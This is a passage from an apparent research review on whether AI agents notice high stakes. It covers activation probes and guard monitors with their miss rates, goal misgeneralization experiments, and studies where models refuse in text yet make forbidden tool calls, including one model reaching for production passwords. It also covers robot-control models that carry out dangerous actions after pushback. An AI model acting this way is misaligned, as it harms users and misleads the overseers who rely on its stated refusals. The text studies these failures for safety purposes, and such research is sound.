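That is convincing for a new language, which anyone can identify, but less reassuring when the stakes are new. Suppose staff review 20 sessions on a new test server, find them harmless and add them to the familiar data. The detector may then also classify sessions on a live server with similar names and tables as familiar, and so lose one of the few cues it had.

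### Reading the stakes from a model's activations

A monitor can also look for high stakes directly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They define an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that significant harm might follow. A request for medical advice can meet this definition even if the assistant answers perfectly, so the probe's target is closer to the loss L than to the probability p of a mistake.

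Their training data is synthetic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of situations with similar settings and different stakes. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's is losing interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones, lengths and styles. The team kept about 8,000 of them. They also removed messages dominated by telltale words such as "minor", so the probe could not rely on vocabulary alone.

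The probe uses activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Let aₛ be the activation vector at token s. The most successful design on the development data, called an attention probe, learns two vectors. One, θ_v, measures how strongly a token suggests high stakes. The other, θ_q, sets how much weight that token gets:

wₛ = exp(θ_q · aₛ) / Σₜ exp(θ_q · aₜ)

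score = σ( Σₛ wₛ × (θ_v · aₛ) )

The function σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the word "jammer" strongly suggested high stakes, but the probe gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on six existing datasets: conversations that include harmful requests, conversations with tool use, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and human-written prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The average AUROC was 91.6%, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor 55%.

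For an operator, the meaning of those figures depends on how common high-stakes conversations are. Half of each test set was high-stakes, but suppose only 100 of 10,000 real conversations are. The probe would correctly flag 43 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others, so 70% of its alarms would be false and it would miss 57 high-stakes conversations. The language-model monitor would catch 12 more with the same number of false alarms, but would use roughly a million times as much computation.

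The team therefore suggests using the probe as a first filter, with a looser threshold, and passing uncertain cases to a stronger monitor. They consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% reasonable for this filter. That could work when the stronger monitor is another model, but few companies could afford to have people review a third of all traffic.

A single word could still cause the probe to misclassify a message. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Hiding a dangerous request behind a harmless one, such as a request for a Barcelona travel itinerary, could also lower the probe's score.

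### Who decided which conversations were high-stakes?

GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text in the training data and the six test sets from 1 to 10, and also scored its own confidence. The researchers discarded texts with stakes scores from 4 to 7 or low confidence, and labelled the rest high-stakes or low-stakes.

Human annotators also scored samples. Their scores, converted to high or low, matched GPT-4o's label 86.7% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other (77.6%). Agreement was lowest on the prompts written to elicit harm, where two humans agreed only 58.3% of the time. The labels for most of the datasets therefore seem a fair reading of what the text suggests.

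But the human annotators judged the same text as GPT-4o, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels capture stakes the text leaves out. If the delete request had been in the test set, it would have received the same label on both days. If that label was "low", a probe that did not flag Tuesday's request would have counted as correct. Discarding the ambiguous texts probably made the test easier too, because a text whose stakes depend on unstated facts is likely to get a middling score. The study shows that a probe can detect stakes that a text states or implies, but it does not test whether a probe can detect hidden ones.

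McKenzie and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that quoting a stock price is routine in most settings but becomes high-stakes when an agent supplies real-time trading information to a financial company. The probe missed many high-stakes conversations in ToolACE, the dataset with tool use, because their stakes depended on context in this way. Even in those cases, GPT-4o had inferred the high stakes from the available text. Training on as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probe, but GPT-4o had labelled those examples too, so the gain reflects adaptation to a new kind of text.

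These limits make it hard to compare the probe's 43% recall with MOOD's 45.7%. MOOD's figure concerns whether the assistant misbehaved in an unfamiliar way, while the probe's concerns how much could go wrong in the situation. An expected-loss rule needs both. For example, it may be worth interrupting a competent agent's command to a hospital system but not a sycophantic answer about spark plugs.

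### Monitors for agents with tools

Guard models made for chat work poorly on agents. *HINTBench* (2026) tests guard models on records of agent runs, some of which go wrong without any attacker. These failures are closer to an accidental deletion than the attacks in most security benchmarks are. Three widely used guard models, LlamaGuard3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, caught between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe runs. Two versions of AgentDoG, a guard model for agents, caught 91% to 96%, but they recognised only 7% to 14% of safe runs as safe. Their recall was therefore at most about ten points above their false-positive rate, which is little better than flagging runs at random.

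Training on the right kind of data appears to help a lot. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains guard models on runs by agents that operate computers. One of these models caught 95.2% of unsafe runs on ATBench, a separate benchmark whose records have a different format, and its overall accuracy was 86.4%. Those figures and its reported F1 score (which combines recall and precision) imply that it flagged roughly a fifth of the safe runs. That is too many for a monitor that stops the agent each time, but may be acceptable for one that triggers a second check.

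Two groups have applied probes to individual tool calls. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the risk tier of an agent's next tool call before the call runs. This is the nearest published equivalent to a stakes detector for agents. The probe was right on 90.3% of 987 held-out calls by GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. However, 818 of its correct answers were on low-risk calls, so a rule that always answered "low" would have been right at least 83% of the time. The probe correctly identified only 24 medium-risk calls and had trouble separating that tier from the others. If a tier depends only on the tool and the text of the command, the detection limit applies to this probe too.

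*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses probes to detect mistakes in tool calls, so it addresses p but not L. Probes on the middle layers generalised to types of error absent from their training. This is encouraging because an operator who knows from other records that a database is live could combine that fact with a probe's estimate of p.

Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still not give an operator a usable alarm. Gao retested high-stakes detection on data from McKenzie and colleagues, apparently using only the medical reports, with a monitor that combined activations and word statistics. The monitor had an AUROC of 95.7%, and it caught 64% and 74% of high-stakes texts at thresholds meant to keep false positives below 5% and 10%. This is a good result, because the actual false-positive rates were only 0.7%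 and 2.3%. However, medical reports were also the only dataset on which the original probes had done well at strict thresholds.

The results for agents were much worse. AgentDojo is a benchmark that attacks agents by planting instructions in the data their tools return. Gao had a small open model attempt each task ten times and used probes on its activations to predict whether it would obey the planted instructions. The probe with the highest AUROC, 92.2%, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when the false-alarm limit was 5%. Another probe caught 20 of the 38 at a 10% limit, but it raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the test too small to settle how well such monitors work.

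Repeated attempts make false alarms harder to control. If each of ten safe attempts independently has a 5% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, an engineer needs at least 59 independent safe cases, even if none of them triggers an alarm. Gao's second agent test, in which a model used business software through a browser, had only 23 safe cases, so no threshold met this standard, although the AUROC was 87.4%. Both agent tests concern whether a run will go wrong, so neither measures stakes.

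### Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained new probes on the synthetic data from McKenzie and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than the one used for the original probe. The best AUROC was 99.6% on held-out synthetic messages but only 77.4% on real conversations from HH-RLHF, where the original probe had reached about 95%. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but other differences between the set-ups probably contributed, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probe for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.7% across the six datasets.

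They then added the "high-stakes" direction to the model's activations while it processed low-stakes conversations. When they asked the model whether a conversation was high-stakes, its answer moved strongly towards yes. When they let it write the next reply, the replies barely changed. Another model rated how high-stakes the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.67 to 2.38. On synthetic messages the change was larger, from 4.08 to 7.54. Each average covers only 24 replies, and the rating did not measure whether the model became more careful. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model will act differently just because a probe can detect the stakes from its activations.

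## What do goal misgeneralization experiments show about noticing the change that matters?

Experiments with small game-playing agents show that an agent can keep its skills when its environment changes and still fail to respond to what changed, even when the change is in plain view. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider this failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

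Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that it earns more reward. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of the problem.

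Success rates alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. But a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was probably only better at surviving long enough to bump into coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that making the coin invisible hardly changed its agent's average reward.

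Another of Shah and colleagues' games comes closer to a stakes shift. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, unless it has picked up a shield. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The agent could see the whole board, but it only partly adjusted to the monsters' absence. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had experienced boards without monsters and switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

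### What variation in training changes

A little variation in the coin's position during training was enough to fix the agent's behavior in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. An agent in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a wider area around that corner. The agent improved as the area grew, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

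Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that levels in which the wrong goal does badly can be too rare in training to help. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses, on average, at most the share of training levels in which that goal does badly. If training is allowed to stop at least that far below the best possible average reward, it may stop at such an agent. For example, if the coin moves in one level out of 1,000 and training stops within 1% of the best score, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% and counts as good enough. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the 2% result suggests that training often does better.

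Their remedy uses regret, which is the best reward possible on a level minus the reward the agent gets. A second program searches for levels with high regret and adds them to training. An agent that ignores the coin has low regret when the coin is at the end of the level and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the program keeps adding levels where the coin has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained almost perfectly this way comes close to the best possible reward on any mix of levels the program can generate. In their grid-world experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't eliminate it.

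The proof assumes that the program can create the levels that matter and that the reward is correct in them. To use the method on a database agent, developers would need training tasks in which some deletions do serious harm, and a reward that reflects that harm. If every task runs in a sandbox where deletions do almost no harm, the search won't find any seriously harmful deletions to train on.

### Asking for help, mostly too late

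Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained this agent with the coin at the right-hand end, and trained a second agent, the expert, with coins in random places to stand in for a human supervisor. On 1,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, the first agent could ask for help at any time step, and the expert then chose the action for that step. The researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking because the cost of a supervisor's time varies widely between applications.

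Five of the methods measured uncertainty in the agent's choice of action. At each step the agent gives every possible action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. The five measures were the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action drawn, the logit of that action, and the entropy, which is large when the probabilities are spread evenly. The agent asked for help when the entropy was high or, with the other four methods, when the measure was low. The thresholds came from the training levels. For instance, if the threshold was the 20th percentile of values seen in training, the agent asked on about 20% of test steps.

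All five methods of deciding when to ask for help did better than never asking, and none did significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Its uncertainty apparently rose when the level didn't end as usual, after it had already missed the coin. A database agent with this pattern would delete a table and then ask for help when its next query returned an error.

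Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the one-class method that scores an input by its distance from a learned centre. They applied it to the raw image of the game and, separately, to the agent's own features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. Deep SVDD clearly beat the uncertainty measures when it used the agent's features, but only barely when it used raw images. However, an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the uncertainty measures and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Random requests probably did well because many of them came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also spread its requests over the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

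Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level after the agent's first request for help. Two simple methods did best, asking when the highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The fixed-probability method works because an agent that is still playing after many steps has probably missed the coin, and the expert can go back for it. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal, reaching the wall, being harmless in CoinRun. He suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal, which would be a much better model of an irreversible deletion.

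### Did the agent represent the coin at all?

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the expert should act. Both helpers did far better than asking the expert at random. They are a diagnostic tool and not a practical method, because real operators rarely have access to the situations their agent will face.

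The helper that received raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, and its requests did not appear to depend on the coin. The authors infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so any method that relies on them without further training will be fundamentally limited.

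This inference is plausible, but the result does not establish it. A helper trained by reinforcement learning may rely on ledges because they are easy to use, even if the features contain weak information about the coin. A more direct test would train a probe to predict from the features whether the coin is visible, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one. Langosco and colleagues provide related evidence from the critic, the part of their agent that predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's prediction, but maps of which pixels affected the prediction occasionally highlighted the coin. There is therefore better evidence that the agent does not use the coin than that it does not represent it.

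The distinction may not matter much for novelty detection, because a detector can easily miss a faint trace among thousands of other features. The two versions of Deep SVDD may have failed for different reasons. The raw images contained the coin, as the first helper's success proves, but it took up very few pixels. The agent's features may have contained almost nothing about the coin.

### From a moved coin to a live database

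Shah and colleagues warn that a learned goal may depend on any feature that stayed fixed in training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life keeps booking restaurants after the pandemic starts, even if it knows she would prefer video calls.

An agent that trains only in sandboxes always faces the same low stakes. Deleting a database does no real harm there, so the agent gets the same reward whether or not it considers what the database is worth. In CoinRun, every reward came from the coin, but the agent still learned to run right rather than seek the coin, because running right worked just as well in training. Training is even less likely to produce a feature for a server name that never affects the reward. A detector that reads the agent's features could then miss the switch to a live database, even if the server's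 name is in the input.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal account of this underlying problem, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between an intended objective U and another objective Ũ if both have the same best policies under every training distribution σ:

argmax_π E[U | σ, π] = argmax_π E[Ũ | σ, π]  for every σ used in training

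Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Suppose U is "finish the task, but pause when the expected loss from continuing exceeds the loss from pausing", and Ũ is "finish the task". In a sandbox, the loss from pausing exceeds the expected loss from a deletion. Never pausing is therefore best under both objectives, so no amount of sandbox training can distinguish them. On the live database, only U requires a pause.

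Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective if the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training and the environment is ambiguous between two objectives that diverge substantially elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that supply reward more often, and "finish the task" is simpler than a goal with an exception for rare losses.

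Ambiguity also makes it hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. "Run right" and "reach the wall" both explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent then ran through the wall in all 114 trials, although the critic's value estimate was highest when the agent stood beside it.

In Friedl and colleagues' model, an agent can adapt its policy to every shift, so an agent with the wrong goal may well detect that a database is live and delete the table anyway. Representing the stakes in more detail would not correct such an agent. In CoinRun, the stakes seem to be visible but unnoticed, whereas the restaurant-booking assistant notices the change and carries on.

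Asking a person which goal they meant can resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and used a proprietary algorithm to work out two candidate goals. A person looked at an image illustrating each goal and picked the coin. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for a version that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone. The agent had to explore the new setting before it could ask, which is harmless in a game but could do damage on a live database.

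### Do language models escape the problem?

The main objection to this argument is that language models start learning about stakes before developers reward them for any task. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human text, including many accounts of lost data and of people who checked before deleting anything. When a text states or implies the stakes, probes can detect them in the models' activations. A CoinRun agent starts with no knowledge of coins, so its failure to respond to a moved coin is weak evidence about what a language model represents.

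The objection largely defeats the claim that language models don't represent stakes that never varied in training. It is weaker against the claim that such training gives a model no reason to use what it represents. Shah and colleagues found a simple case of this in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer works out sums such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. When a sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The model presumably had enough knowledge to skip the question, but every example had included questions. Gopher is several generations old and learned this pattern from a prompt, so the case shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is today.

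Models may also be able to recognize risk but not act on it until a prompt calls for it. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 language models and 144 tool-use tasks. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17 points. Telling them to quit in specific situations, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the reminder about safety, rather than the option to quit, may have caused the improvement. Under either explanation, the models were capable of more caution than they showed by default.

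Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found a similar gap in coding agents. The leading models of early 2026 scored 75% to 89% when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice that something was missing and ask for it. The benchmark tests whether models notice missing information, not a change in stakes. Elfeki and colleagues say further reinforcement learning can close the gap, which fits the CoinRun finding that agents learn to respond to what training varies.

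A separate question is whether knowledge from pretraining survives later training in sandboxes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how successive stages of training combine, using agents that look for coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 108 agents to pursue either one object or two different objects in sequence, then tested each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

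Shape generally mattered more than colour. In Brown and Young's model of this process, each feature has a saliency, which works like a learning rate. Suppose shape has a saliency of 2 and colour has a saliency of 1, and training on one feature does not affect the value of another. After an agent learns to pursue a red cross, a blue cross has 2² / (2² + 1²) = 80% of the red cross's value in the model, a red ring has 20%, and an object that shares no feature with the red cross gains no value.

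The agents still valued features from the first stage of training after the second, even features that the second goal lacked. This gives some support to the objection, because a concern for stakes that a model acquires early might survive later training that never rewards it. But when both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. By analogy, a model rewarded for finishing tasks in several stages of training could be less able to learn a habit of pausing that developers try to add at the end. Both analogies are loose. The agents were small image networks trained from scratch, with one random seed each, and predicting text is a very different first stage from pursuing a red cross.

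Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so researchers cannot tell which situations are new to a model. Even a situation absent from later training may be common in the pretraining text.

### Caution when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut's research agenda starts from the view that no training can cover every situation an agent will meet. In one example, a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so getting better at making coffee will not help. Plaut proposes that agents learn to recognise such situations, then ask for help or take a safe fallback action such as doing nothing.

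Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the case where mistakes are irreparable. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances and can ask a mentor only a limited number of questions. Small risks compound quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

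Plaut summarises related work proving that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when errors are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. A change in stakes can break the first assumption. Plaut concedes that such smoothness assumptions work poorly when two similar situations differ in whether an error can be repaired.

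The assumption depends on how the system describes each situation. If the description records which database the connection reaches and whether a backup exists, the system can treat Monday's and Tuesday's deletions as very different despite their identical wording, and the agent has a reason to ask.

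## Does safe behaviour in chat carry over when the same request leads to an action?

Safe behaviour in chat often fails to carry over to actions, although the gap varies greatly between models and experiments. Under the expected-loss rule, a model should be at least as cautious when it acts as when it talks, because a harmful action usually causes a larger loss L than a harmful reply.

Some researchers measure the gap between chat and action by giving a model the same request twice, once as plain chat and once with tools that could carry it out, and comparing the results. Others always provide tools, score the model's words and tool calls separately, and look for runs where the two disagree.

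### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored both the text and the tool calls that a model produced in each run. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools from six regulated fields such as medicine and finance. The requests were for off-limits data, and most used a known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training. A run counts as a GAP case if the model makes at least one forbidden tool call but refuses the request in its final reply and reveals none of the planted personal data there.

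One version of the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised and to explain why if they could not comply. Even with this safety-reinforced prompt, every model produced GAP cases, with 219 in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. Among runs where the model refused in its final reply, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With a different prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's share was 79.3%.

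Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they look. The refusal comes after the tool calls, so a model that looked up a patient's record, saw what it contained and then declined to share it counts as a GAP case. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so a final refusal in those runs may just repeat the denial. Refusing after a tool call can still keep information private, but it can't undo an action such as deleting a table.

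In its reasoning during one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls did block those calls, but the model had no evidence beforehand that they would.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports the same split without jailbreaks, with models sometimes refusing a harmful request in writing while still calling a tool to act on it. The study tested seven small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. Of the harmful calls the models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.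 Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but on average across the models, 74.5% of the replies that followed a call were harmful.

The split seems less common across a wider range of models. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) put unethical workplace requests to 30 models in five languages. Models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 cases, and in 8.57% of those they made a harmful call while also refusing or raising an ethical objection. An AI judge assigned that label, and in a small check a human agreed with it only two-thirds of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain.

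### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used the matched design. They wrote harmful and harmless requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each one as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus a pushier, jailbreak-style prompt. This produced 384 matched harmful triples for each of five open-weight models. They used twenty fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those asking for protected health data. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

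A plain count of unsafe calls would mix up how readily a model accepts harmful requests in general with how often its refusals fail to carry over. The team therefore used a measure called conditioned divergence, which includes only requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. The table gives the figures for all five models. The last column is derived from their overall rates of unsafe calls.

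| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call when the model had not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal in chat partly predicts what a model will do with tools, since every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests. Llama's rate was about half as high on the refused requests. Qwen's was only ten percentage points lower, so its chat refusals were a poor guide to its actions. Command R's 10% rate is weak evidence of safety because the model rarely used tools. It made a call on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

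A system prompt with explicit safety reminders lowered the divergence in every model. Gemma's fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. The jailbreak-style prompt made less difference than the presence of tools. It raised the divergence in two models and left it the same or slightly lower in the others.

The chat requests never mention tools, while the tool versions name a specific tool to use, so the requests differ in wording as well as in tool access. Even in chat, a model will sometimes refuse one phrasing of a request and accept another, so wording probably explains part of the difference between chat and tool behaviour.

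### Why restoring the refusal signal only partly helps

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. To find such a direction, the team averaged the activation vectors for harmful chat prompts (μ_harm) and harmless ones (μ_benign) at the last token before the reply. They then scaled the difference to length 1:

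r = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

For a prompt with activation vector h, the refusal activation is a = r · h. Adding tools lowered the refusal activation in every model except Llama. Within each model, a low value predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well, with an AUROC of 76% to 86%.

If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The team tested this by patching, which replaces the refusal activation in the tool version of a prompt with its value from the chat version:

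h′ = h + (a_chat − a_tools) × r

If the refusal activation is 100 in chat and 40 with tools, patching adds 60 along r and changes nothing else at that layer. This prevented 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few before patching. In most of these cases, the patched model made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls that patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

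The patch probably had a weak effect for several reasons. Refusal may also depend on directions, layers or tokens that the patch doesn't change. Llama's signal had hardly fallen, so there was little to restore. The direction is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often. Pushing the activations further along r stops more unsafe calls, but in Mistral and Llama the strength that stopped nearly all of them also stopped 87% to 90% of harmless calls.

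Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, suggest instead that the model still has the relevant information when it acts, but that this information has little influence on the action. They gave three open-weight models the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block an action. In the other, it chose among possible tool calls. A probe trained on activations from the judgement form also distinguished permitted from forbidden actions in the tool-call form, with an AUROC of 76% to 88%. But changes to the activations that strongly pushed the judgement towards "block" had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as changes designed to alter that choice directly.

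Like Bajwa and Poesio's steering experiment, this gives reason to doubt that a model will act safely once it represents the danger. However, Chen and colleagues mostly measured small changes in the probability of each candidate call, and the forbidden actions broke stated workplace rules. More serious harms might influence the model's choice more.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also make it less likely to act on them. Nawal and colleagues trained their models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 95% of harmless calls. The same training made two other models stop using the tool even for harmless requests and caused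 another to repeat tool-call tokens. The team trained each model only once, so the results don't show how reliably text training carries over to actions.

### From chat to a robot arm

The studies of tool calls compare two or three conditions at most, so they can't show which part of the change from chat to action matters. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) uses six settings, from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm. The benchmark has eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen. In each, an ordinary instruction is dangerous because of something in the scene. For example, a user asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. In every setting, the model's input includes the information that reveals the hazard, but that information is never in the instruction.

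The six settings are:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and says what an imagined robot should do.
2. The model reads the same description but is told that it is the robot.
3. An image replaces the description.
4. The model writes a full plan of robot commands from a sensor log.
5. The model issues one command at a time and gets an updated text log after each.
6. The model controls a simulated arm in the same way, using camera images.

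If a model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. An episode is unsafe if the model carries out the dangerous action, whether before or after pushback. Each of six models attempted every task ten times per setting. There were 11,480 episodes in total, including those with harmless versions of the tasks and versions that offered a safe alternative. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes that were unsafe.

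| Model | 1. Chat, imagined robot | 2. Chat, as the robot | 3. Image | 4. Plan | 5. Loop, text | 6. Loop, simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 1% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 15% | 24% | 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 39% | 59% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
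| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 11% | 21% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| All six | 14% | 13% | 24% | 32% | 38% | 47% |

Overall, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and the rate increased in all eleven tasks. The rise came from the three open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The three closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, showed no measurable increase. Their combined rate fell by 1 point (95% interval −13 to +8), so a modest rise remains possible.

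DeepSeek's results show why a chat test can mislead. In chat it was as safe as the two GPT models, but with the simulated arm it was nearly as unsafe as Qwen. Claude Fable 5.2's totals were steady, but its behaviour changed between settings. It carried out the original instruction in about 8% of episodes in the first four settings and only 1% in the two loops. But when it first declined and the operator pushed back, it gave way 17% of the time in the first four settings and 25% in the loops. Some of the caution comes from providers' safety filters rather than the models, because Alt counts blocked answers as refusals.

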